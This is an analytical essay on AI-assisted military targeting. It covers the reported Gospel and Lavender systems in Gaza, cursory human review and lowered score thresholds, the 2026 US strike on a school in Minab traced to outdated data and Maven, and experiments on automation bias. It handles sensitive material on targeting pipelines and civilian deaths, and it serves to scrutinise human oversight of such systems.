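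To tell these apart, someone has to know which nominations are wrong. A second team could re-examine a random sample of accepted targets with no time limit. Testers could also plant false targets in the list and count how many the reviewers catch as the volume rises. If a cell catches 45 of 50 planted errors when 200 targets arrive in a day, but 30 of 50 when 1,000 arrive, the commander knows how much the extra volume weakens review. If it catches 45 both times, the result supports the claim that faster data work leaves enough attention for review.

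The Army could run this test during peacetime exercises. The Corps developed the system in 90-day cycles tied to regular exercises, with soldiers, developers and testers in the same place. Its commander at the time, General Michael Kurilla, judged progress by how efficient the targeting had become. The Army could also track the number of planted errors caught.

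## Gaza: target lists longer than their reviewers could examine

Armies rarely disclose how long reviewers spend on each target, but some Israeli intelligence officers have told journalists how long they spent during the war in Gaza. The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 240 hostages. The Israeli military reported attacking 15,000 targets in Gaza in the first 35 days.

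The officers spoke anonymously to the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, which described two AI systems. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) draws on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence and covers Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which proposes buildings and other sites to attack. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) uses interviews with six officers to describe a system that rates people as suspected members of armed groups.

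### Gospel: a supply of buildings

Gospel processes surveillance data and recommends places to bomb. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), it reportedly proposes tunnels and other ordinary military targets, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures such as residential towers. Intelligence sources say the army attacks power targets to put public pressure on Hamas. The military says Gospel helps it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

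Before such systems, the air force could run out of targets, which limited the rate of attack. Officers told +972 Magazine that this happened in the operations of 2014 and 2021, after a few weeks or less at 100 to 200 targets a day. In 2019 the army created a Targets Administrative Division, with hundreds of staff, to produce targets faster with AI. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said its machine produced 100 new targets a day in 2021, whereas the army had sometimes produced 50 a year in Gaza.

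Fifty targets a year can't be typical, because the army struck more than 5,000 in 2014 alone, a hundred years' worth at that rate. The number of targets struck is a better guide. In each of the four major operations from 2008 to 2021, the army struck an average of roughly 100 to 190 targets a day, compared with 429 a day in the first 35 days of the 2023 war.

One member of the new division said there was "no time to delve deep into the target", and that his superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. A former officer said that someone looks at each target before an attack but need not spend long on it. Yet 200 people working ten hours a day would have more than four and a half hours of staff time for each of 429 targets a day. Many of the staff no doubt had other duties, and the division may have produced far more targets than the air force struck. Still, pressure to produce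 more targets may explain the hurry better than a lack of staff.

### Lavender: a score for each resident

Lavender starts with records of people the military already regards as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It looks for characteristics these people share, then searches for them in data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a possible target.

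A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of the signals intelligence unit 8200, describes a similar "target machine". The book's possible signs of membership in a militant group include being in a chat group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Sariel saw people as a bottleneck in both finding and approving targets, although he wrote that humans would still decide whether to attack.

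Human Rights Watch infers from a February 2023 presentation by a Unit 8200 officer that the technique is probably positive unlabelled learning. The training data mark some people as members and leave everyone else unmarked. The unmarked group contains both civilians and unidentified members, so the program has no confirmed civilians to learn from. An unmarked man whose calls resemble a militant's may be an unidentified militant or a militant's brother.

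Officers told Abraham that Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone a militant once owned. A source who had worked with the development team said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He didn't regard them as militants, and thought their inclusion made the system more likely to flag civilians.

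Some of the signs in Sariel's book are also less reliable in wartime. Frequent moves may suggest that a man is in hiding, but by late November 2023 about 1.7 million people in Gaza, roughly three-quarters of the population, had left their homes. It is not publicly known whether the developers corrected for this.

### Twenty seconds for each name

In earlier wars, Abraham's sources said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a commander, then find out where he lived and when he was there. Staff could do this by hand for a few dozen people. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, including junior members, whom it had not routinely tracked.

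Lavender was at first only an aid to this work. About two weeks into the war, the sources said, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without checking why someone was on them or looking at the underlying intelligence. Four of the six sources said the system had marked some 37,000 people, most of them junior. One of the four, a senior officer called B., said the number kept changing and that this was its peak.

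The best-known figure also comes from B., who said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant and did "dozens" a day. He checked only that the target was a man, by listening to the voice. The military wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice meant the machine had probably made a mistake. If the voice was male, he could approve the bombing once someone had examined the expected harm to civilians. He said he added nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval".

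Checking 37,000 people takes about 206 person-hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,170 at 10 minutes each. The cell of 20 reviewers in the earlier example, working 12 hours a day, could finish the shorter checks in less than a day and the longer ones in 26 days.

These totals only show the scale, because nobody has reported that the army spent 20 seconds on every name. The 20-second figure comes from one officer and applies to junior suspects. Many of the 37,000 were probably never attacked, since OPB reported that Israel had struck about 22,000 targets of all kinds by mid-December.

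If B.'s "dozens" means 60 men a day, his checks took 20 minutes in total. In a ten-hour shift, he could have given each man ten minutes. He surely had other work to do, but at 20 minutes a day he had not run out of time for checks. B. said the army dropped the fuller checks because the machine was mostly right, and that this "saved a lot of time".

### What a voice can reveal

Suppose Lavender lists 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and a woman answers the phone in ten of the wrong cases. The reviewer removes those ten, which leaves 90 errors among 990 names and lowers the error rate from 10 per cent to 9.1 per cent. Even if reviewers never make a mistake in this check, it can't show whether a man is a civilian.

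According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. Checking that the voice was male would catch a phone passed to a wife but miss all of these cases. A longer check, such as comparing the voice with an old recording of the suspect, might catch them. The reviewer had formal authority, but by these accounts he had neither the information nor the instructions to use it, so the check falls well short of meaningful intervention.

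### Ninety per cent of what?

The army approved the wider use of Lavender after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets and found that it was right about 90 per cent of the time. The 10 per cent error rate comes from this check.

The sample of 300 names was large enough to give the 90 per cent result a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way. But Abraham reports that the test measured whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, a broader category than membership of its military wing. The test also did not show whether the person was still using the phone that the software tracked.

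The result also applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. At 90 per cent accuracy, 33,300 of the 37,000 names would have been correct, but +972 Magazine cites an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. For both figures to hold, Lavender would have had to find all 30,000, plus at least 3,300 members of Islamic Jihad. The more likely explanation seems to be that the error rate was above 10 per cent when the list was at its longest, although the estimate may have been too low, or the army may have used a broader definition of membership. If the two groups had 35,000 members in all, and Lavender found 80 per cent of them, 9,000 of the 37,000 names, or 24 per cent, would have been wrong.

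B. defended the statistical approach. He said that everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted the machine more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort judgment, and nobody has published an error rate for Israeli officers who choose targets by hand, so they may have been wrong more than one time in ten.

Another officer argued that an analyst's time was worth spending on senior commanders but not on junior militants, and that the army had to live with the resulting errors. This makes sense as a way to ration scarce analysts, but it assumes that the army had to attack junior militants in their homes, which it generally hadn't done in earlier wars. At a 10 per cent error rate, a list of 50 commanders contains 5 mistakes and a list of 37,000 people contains 3,700. The number of innocent people at risk therefore grew 740-fold,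 even if the machine was as accurate as the officers it replaced.

### What the military denies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject most of this account. The table compares the main claims with the military's replies to the Guardian and +972 Magazine.

| Claim | Who made it | The military's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people for attack | Four officers | There is no such kill list. The system is a database, and its entries are not confirmed as lawful targets |
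| The check on a junior suspect took about 20 seconds | One officer | An analyst must examine every target independently |
| About 10 per cent of those marked were not militants | Officers citing an internal sample | The military uses no AI that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one, and it gives no error rate |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect | Two officers | Commanders assess the expected harm separately for each target |

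In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". This is hard to reconcile with the February 2023 presentation, in which the head of data science at Unit 8200 described machine learning "for finding new terrorists" and said the army had used it in 2021. The two statements are compatible if the military counts only an analyst's final decision as identifying someone. But the IDF also denies having a system that "tries to predict" whether a person is a terrorist, and a score for the likelihood of membership looks very much like a prediction.

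The rest of the reply mostly describes what IDF directives require, and, as with US doctrine, officers may do less than that. Such a lapse would not fully reconcile the accounts, because Abraham's sources say the army told them they did not need to examine the intelligence. The text of the October 2023 orders would show which account is right, but the military has not released it.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale, though it denies that people have stopped examining them.

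Independent confirmation is limited. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 Magazine shared its sources' accounts with The Guardian, so the newspaper's reporting on Lavender is not a separate check. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that reports when a marked person enters a particular place, a function that Abraham's sources attribute to software called "Where's Daddy?". But the organization could not document when and where the military used any of these tools, or how much other intelligence its officers consulted. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a mid-2024 commentary from a British defence think tank, says outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but concludes that the evidence suggests the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

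The legal dispute is largely about how much evidence is needed to treat someone as a target. The military says that a member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, and Human Rights Watch argues that the laws of war presume a person to be a civilian. These positions are compatible if someone establishes whether a man is a member or a civilian before an attack. A high score can be a good reason to look at him more closely. If officers treat it as proof, they reverse the presumption, and he becomes a target unless they happen to clear him by his voice.

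### Who made the list so long?

The army could have shortened the list by raising the score threshold. B. said officers instead lowered it on days when no target scored high enough, because their superiors kept demanding more: "They really shouted at us." At times the definition of a Hamas operative was so broad that the machine listed police and civil defence workers, and B. thought it would be a shame to waste bombs on them.

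A lower threshold adds names that are less certain to belong on the list. In an invented example, a strict threshold lists 20,000 people, 800 of them (4 per cent) wrongly, and a looser one lists 37,000, 3,700 of them (10 per cent) wrongly. Of the 17,000 added names, 2,900 are wrong, or 17 per cent, which is well above the overall rate. Reviewers with 2,000 hours in total could give each person 6 minutes under the strict threshold but just over 3 under the looser one, even though the added names need more time.

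Another officer said that he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank to make alone. He had treated the drop as a shortfall to correct, although it could also have meant that fewer people met the standard.

This is the clearest case so far of a military creating its own time pressure. Junior suspects asleep at home did not require the quick decisions that incoming missiles do. Officers told Abraham that the army considered these men too unimportant to justify expensive bombs, and one called them "garbage targets". If a man left home before a check was complete, the tracking software could report when he next returned.

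The full text of Abraham's investigation, also published as Transcend Media Service's *‘Lavender’* (2024), describes a case in which the army had hours to recheck a target's location. He was at home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he had moved to another house with his family, but two other families with children were in the building that was bombed. A second check just before the strike might have revealed this.

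The military could fairly reply that it was fighting thousands of men who might shoot at its soldiers the next day, and that each day's delay could put them at risk. That is a reason to move quickly against fighters who pose a near threat, but a weaker reason to lower the threshold on slow days, when reviewers had fewer good targets to review.

Commanders' demand for more targets and the software reinforced each other. Commanders had also wanted more targets in 2014 and 2021, but the supply ran out. Software that can always offer more names removes that limit, though it doesn't force anyone to accept them. One officer said that if an attack failed he moved on, because another 36,000 targets were waiting.

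### The rules on civilian deaths

Even a perfect list of militants would not have protected their families. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, when previously it had allowed none. An American general who served in the campaign against Islamic State said that the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

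Suppose the army bombs 100 suspects at home, each with ten civilians in the house, and Lavender is wrong about ten of the suspects. The strikes kill 1,010 civilians, counting the ten misidentified men and the 1,000 people who lived with the suspects. If reviewers caught all ten errors, the army would make 90 strikes and kill 900 civilians, 11 per cent fewer. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike would rule out all 100 strikes and so prevent all the deaths, even if the errors stayed on the list.

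B. said that the limit dropped from 15 to five after the first week, while the software stayed in use. He said the lower limit made attacks very difficult because the army could not bomb a house with the whole family at home. The army then raised the limit again.

The software multiplied the number of strikes to which the rule applied. With the same permissive limit but only 50 hand-picked targets, the houses in the example would have contained 500 civilians, compared with tens of thousands if there were thousands of targets. Harm on that scale required both the long list and the high limit, so it makes little sense to divide the deaths between them.

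Automation also affected how officers applied the limit. In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a lot of time finding out how many people were in a house before an attack. Now, the sources said, software took the number of pre-war residents and reduced it by the estimated share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half had gone, a house with ten residents counted as five people and passed a limit of five. Even if the estimate was accurate for the neighbourhood, the count could be wrong for nearly every house. The house in this example might be empty, still hold all ten residents, or shelter three families who had fled from somewhere else.

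Evidence from Human Rights Watch gives some independent support for doubting such estimates. In May 2024 the group found data that the military had apparently put online by mistake. The data included population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza, which matched a ten-year-old census. The group could not confirm what the military used the data for. It also warns that monitoring based on phone signals can miss people whose phones have no power, and Israel had cut Gaza's electricity supply.

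In earlier wars, army staff checked after an attack whether the target was dead and how many others had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. These checks could reveal errors, but officers say staff skipped them for low-ranking suspects during this war to save time. A reviewer who approved the wrong man might never find out, because successful and mistaken strikes both appeared in the air force's report as a destroyed building.

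The sources disagree about how long the mass attacks on junior suspects lasted. An officer called E. said they took place only in the first week or two, and the army stopped them mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. If so, the attacks ended at about the time the army approved using Lavender's lists without further checks, and most would have come before the 20-second routine. Another source said officers put everyone on the list into the tracking systems a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. Dated records of which strikes began with a Lavender score would settle this, but only the military has them.

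## The strike on a school in Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. US planners had listed the building as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, but it had been a school for about ten years. A reviewer with a recent satellite photograph could probably have found this mistake. A building is easier to check than the names Israeli officers reviewed in Gaza, because people move house and lend out their phones.

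The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg News investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Its reporters spoke to officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and to more than two dozen other people, all of whom asked to stay anonymous. The officials blamed an accumulation of small, preventable failures rather than a single disastrous decision.

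### How many people died

The highest early count, from Iranian state media, was 182 dead: 168 children and 14 teachers (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave a toll of at least 175. In April, the prosecutor of Minab county announced a total of 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. By October, Airwars (2026), whose researchers compare names across many sources, had identified at least 157 dead, 123 of them children no older than 13.

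The later figures are more reliable, because about 40 per cent of the bodies were unrecognisable at first and investigators needed DNA tests for many of them. The prosecutor also lowered a figure that his government had reason to keep high. Drop Site News, an American outlet that interviewed teachers, parents and first responders, also reports at least 156 dead, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). But its numbers of children and teachers match the prosecutor's exactly, so this may not be a separate count.

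The strike came on a Saturday, the first day of the Iranian school week. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45 a.m., about an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Other witnesses quoted by Airwars put it half an hour later. Staff were sending the children home because war had broken out, and many parents had heard this half an hour or less before the strike. A night strike on the building would probably have killed far fewer people, but planners who believe a building is military have no reason to check when children are inside.

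### A school listed as a military base

The building once belonged to the Guard base next door. According to Just Security, a website on law and national security, the two became separate sometime between 2013 and 2016. A fence went up, watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. There was a sports field painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite imagery that dates a new wall to the same years. In commercial images that Bloomberg describes, the work appears complete by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch, painted walls and play markings. The school had also been visible online for years.

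The analysts who maintain the main US database of foreign military sites were the first people who could have corrected the error. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees this database, which US commands use to develop their targets. From 2017, the analysts had about nine years to change the label, and for most of that time no attack on Minab was imminent. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times article, reports that people reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

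One analyst did notice the change and, according to unnamed officials, recorded remarks about it in 2019 in a digital tool that was not linked to the main database. The analyst apparently had three of the conditions for meaningful intervention, namely time, information and understanding. But remarks in that tool could not change the outcome, and more time to review each site would not have solved that problem.

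The main database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering data by hand. An automated replacement is years late. In 2020 GAO, the congressional audit office, criticised long-standing deficiencies in the system. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In the mid-2010s some US target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, so an entry that had been wrong for nine years was not unusual.

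The second chance came when officers at Central Command (Centcom) turned the entry into a target and could have looked at a new image. Just Security says they reportedly drew up the coordinates from the DIA's data without comparing it with current imagery or intelligence. According to a New York Times report cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, targeting officials used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school.

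A seven-year-old image would date from about 2019, after the wall, the pitch and the painted playground were in place, and around the time the analyst noticed them. Either the image was older or less sharp than reported, or it showed a school and nobody recognised it. In the second case, a newer image would have helped only if someone had also looked at it more carefully.

The mistake was easier to make than the photographs of a painted playground suggest. An Associated Press (AP) reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school still lay within the same walled compound as the Guard base, and Livingstone puts it less than 100 yards from a naval installation. Someone glancing at the whole compound could have taken the school for another military building. But AP's analysis, published in the Daily Herald, also found that other targets struck that day had features visible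 from the air that could have identified them as civilian. If so, the failure to check current images affected more than one target.

### The order for an overwhelming first day

In the weeks before the war, the Pentagon looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list because it can disrupt shipping in the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz. A fast first strike reduces the danger to American ships, since missile boats destroyed early can't fire at them.

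Bloomberg's sources say that the administration demanded an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, and that this order shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff entered the Minab site, still under its old label, into the Maven Smart System along with other candidates, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier wars, staff needed hours to prepare such lists and assess how the proposed targets served the operation's aims. With Maven, much of this work took several minutes.

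Under American doctrine, a target then passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. How many chances they have to catch a mistake depends on what each person looks at. Suppose four people check a target, and each independently catches half of all mistakes. Only one mistake in 16 gets past all four. But if all four rely on the same wrong database entry, they will probably all miss the mistake. A lawyer who reads that a building is a Guard naval facility can correctly advise that it is a lawful target in a war, and the launch crew works from coordinates that other people supplied.

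Target vetting, in which specialists check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, is meant to address this problem, but US doctrine makes it optional. The Decoder quotes a former senior intelligence official who found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

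Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counter-terrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. The shortage of skilled reviewers therefore predates both the war and the latest software.

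The United States created much of the time pressure itself. It and Israel chose when to attack, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that this building was an urgent target. Speed mattered more once the war began, because Iran could fire back. Planners could still have left targets with old data until the second day, though this would have reduced the element of surprise.

### One target every 86 seconds

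US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds or less. This strike rate does not show how long anyone had to review a target. Different teams can work on many targets at once, and the Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the military added hundreds of sites to its target lists in the weeks before the war and had developed others over years.

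A rule from queueing theory makes the difference clear:

targets in preparation = targets finished per hour × hours spent on each

A force striking about 42 targets an hour, or one every 86 seconds, must have about 417 in preparation at any moment if it spends ten hours on each, but only about four if it spends six minutes. A force can also prepare its whole target list before the first day of strikes.

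The review time per target depends on the number of reviewers and the days they had. Suppose 30 reviewers, each working ten hours a day, share 1,000 targets. Over 20 days they have six hours per target, but if an order cuts the 20 days to two, they have 36 minutes. The strike rate is the same in both cases. The officials quoted by Bloomberg did not say how many days the February order removed, which would show how much the order mattered.

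The strike rate did limit how much people could review on the day itself. With 20 officers on duty around the clock to give every target a last check before its strike, each check could have lasted at most 29 minutes. A single officer would have had 86 seconds per target. The pace also left little time to learn from mistakes. Bloomberg reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the school strike. At 42 targets an hour, about 250 more strikes would take place during a six-hour investigation, and some of those may rest on equally old data.

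If the missing check had meant spending ten minutes comparing each of 1,000 targets with a recent image, it would have taken 167 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 14 people. The list of candidates was presumably longer than the list of targets struck, and some sites would have needed more than ten minutes, but the work would still have been small compared with planning a war. Haste helps explain why nobody made the check, but there was probably time for it.

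### Who was supposed to notice old data

Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some expected the system to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear why they expected this.

Palantir replied that it answers neither for the data in the system nor for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software failed. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. But they said that users of such tools often develop an understanding of them that differs from the contract.

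Palantir may be right about the contract, but the users' belief was understandable. An officer who sees many data feeds joined on Maven's map could easily suppose that something had compared them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warned of the same assumption in air planning. Several former senior officers now work for Palantir. Some have high-level clearances and keep the software running at Centcom's headquarters, so they could have corrected the belief. A date beside each target, showing when a person last verified it, would also have helped.

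CNN reported a different account in July from three unnamed sources, who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency". According to Common Dreams' summary of the report, senior officers received messages that the intelligence was years old, yet the targets went onto the strike list.

In Bloomberg's account, people trusted the software to warn them and it didn't, whereas in CNN's they carried on despite software warnings. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in one system and later reviewers worked in another, or if different people were involved. It is unclear whether the platform in CNN's account is part of Maven.

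An officer might also dismiss warnings about old data if there were too many of them, as F-35 supervisors dismissed false alarms. If 600 of 1,000 targets carried the same warning, the officer could not tell from it which one was a school. But most of the F-35 alarms were wrong, while a warning that the data is old is correct even if the building has not changed, and 600 of them would be a good reason to delay the list.

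### A civilian-protection team of one

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians because the military had misidentified its target. The Biden administration then built up teams to prevent such errors. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a 2022 strategy that called for more thorough planning before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians are. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025.

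Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut several of these teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in all, according to people with direct knowledge who spoke to Bloomberg. Centcom's own team went from ten people to one. Nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. The officials said this was because the team had lost its staff and Centcom had decided not to involve it in planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine, though they were never mandatory.

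If a specialist needs half an hour per target, 1,000 targets take 500 hours. Ten people working 12 hours a day could finish in just over four days, but one person would need about six weeks. Restoring the staff would have helped only if Centcom had also consulted them.

Bloomberg reports that it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about Minab. There is good reason to think it might have, because these specialists start by mapping where civilians live, work and study, and don't rely only on the target database entry. Their check is closer to the independent kind that lets one mistake in 16 through. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. Some of them, like her interviewee Wes Bryant, had worked on the programme, so they are not neutral judges of its value.

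### Weighing the explanations

The wrong database entry is the one failure without which this strike would probably not have happened. Haste can't explain the entry, which stayed wrong for years when nobody was rushing to attack Iran. This kind of error can also happen without AI, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade had shown.

But an old entry causes harm only when someone acts on it without rechecking it. Haste, missing staff and trust in software help explain why nobody rechecked this one. These problems also made each other worse, because people rely more on software when a deadline is short, and a one-person team can raise few objections in a few days.

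Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites unnamed sources who blame people for the strike. It also quotes Shanahan's warning that reliance on machine outputs risks "short-circuiting critical human review". These views are compatible, since people decide how much to rely on a machine. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that the old data and the removal of the people who should have verified it were to blame, not the Pentagon's use of AI.

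The published evidence does not show that an AI system chose to attack a school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out. People assigned the label, and officials say they retained the final decision. Maven more likely contributed by letting a small staff assemble a very long target list quickly. Only the planning records could show whether, without Maven, planners would have struck fewer places on the first day and left Minab out, or hit the school anyway because it ranked so high.

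The strength of the evidence varies a good deal between the main claims.

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The building had visible signs of a school by 2018 | Commercial satellite images that several organisations examined |
| The missiles were American | Unnamed officials familiar with the inquiry. Publicly, the US has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the Guard base |
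| An analyst noted the change in 2019 | Unnamed officials |
| The February order shortened the time for finalising targets | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag old data | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry |
| Senior officers ignored alerts about old data | Three unnamed sources, through CNN |
| No civilian-protection specialist reviewed the site | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry |

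Most of what is known about how the process worked internally therefore comes from people whom outsiders can't question. Many may have reason to shift the blame, since a Centcom officer looks better if the DIA's data was at fault, and an intelligence analyst looks better if Centcom skipped a check. The claim about trust in Maven is among the weakest, because the officials did not say how many people held the mistaken belief or whether any of them handled this target. In the spring, the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* said it was unclear whether AI had played any role at Minab. Bloomberg's later reporting makes it more likely that AI played a role but doesn't establish how large that role was.

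### The UN finding and the American position

A UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Its report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The report covers Minab and a second strike the same day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd. On Minab, the mission found that US forces had broken their duty to do "everything feasible" to check that their target was military. It judged this worse than negligence.

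Review time matters legally because the law asks what checks were "feasible". A soldier under fire can't do much checking. But if the attacker chose the date, and ten minutes spent examining a recent photograph could have revealed the error, it is hard to argue that verification was impossible.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first suggested that Iran had hit the school. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Trump still told Fox News on 14 July that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians", which doesn't address the UN mission's finding about verification. The Defense Department declined to comment on the UN report. In the interview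 that WBOI carried, the Drop Site journalist Jeremy Scahill said that Washington had announced no compensation for the families by early October.

The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Centcom. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and Centcom has held it since. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, told Congress he was committed to transparency. In July, lawmakers called on the Pentagon to release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

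In mid-October, sources told Bloomberg that Pentagon leaders intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). As of early December, there was no sign of a release. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, which would keep the 30 days from starting, although officials say the investigation has been all but complete for months.

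### More software to check the targets

Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. They look for facts that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This is some of the checking that Centcom's staff had reportedly believed Maven already did. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions have already caught some anomalies, but didn't say how many or give a rate of false alarms.

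A tool like this could give reviewers more time for the doubtful cases. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets have changed use, and people checking the whole list in a hurry would find five of them. The software flags nine of the ten, along with 50 targets that have not changed use. At half an hour each, reviewers need about 30 hours for the 59 flagged targets, compared with 500 for the full list. If they judge the flagged targets correctly, only one outdated target remains.

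The benefit depends on how many outdated targets the software catches and whether people still check the rest. If it finds only four of the ten, and reviewers stop looking at anything it hasn't flagged, six will get through instead of five, and the reviewers will feel safer than before.

The software needs a second source to compare with the first. In February, the main database alone would have given it a consistent record of a Guard facility. To catch the error, it needed access to the analyst's 2019 note, a recent image or public information about the school. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times they favour automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps, with a person examining any mismatch. This would be inexpensive and might well have caught the Minab error, though it would be less useful for identifying a clinic that opened last week.

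Centcom has also renewed some attention to civilian harm. Cooper told Congress that the command was working to get better at preventing it, and in October the command held a symposium on the subject with technical experts and foreign allies. Its spokesman did not provide staff numbers.

A similar strike could happen again. The Straits Times mentions a series of further incidents that killed or injured civilians in the months after Minab, though it does not say whether old data caused them. The Decoder reports that the replacement for the 1980s database is still years behind schedule, and nobody has reported that the separate systems are now linked. Until they are, an analyst who spots a new school inside an old base can still record it where no targeting officer will see it.

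## Experiments on people who check machine recommendations

Officials say that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven before the Minab strike, but they can't say how common that mistake is. Experiments can measure it under simpler conditions. Researchers give people a task with a known answer and advice that is sometimes wrong, then count how often they follow the wrong advice.

Automation bias, or undue reliance on a machine, can be deadly. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated identification and partly to a practice of defaulting to its automatic settings. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, when people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence for it. In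 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Friend or enemy?

Both papers use the same test. Participants decide whether an aircraft belongs to their own country or to an enemy, judging by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classify ten aircraft under a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. Each time, they give a first answer, usually get a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and can then keep or change their answer.

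The recommendation comes with a note that the adviser either has been extensively tested and trained or is still being tested. The researchers randomize the adviser, the note and whether the advice is correct, so about half of the advice is wrong.

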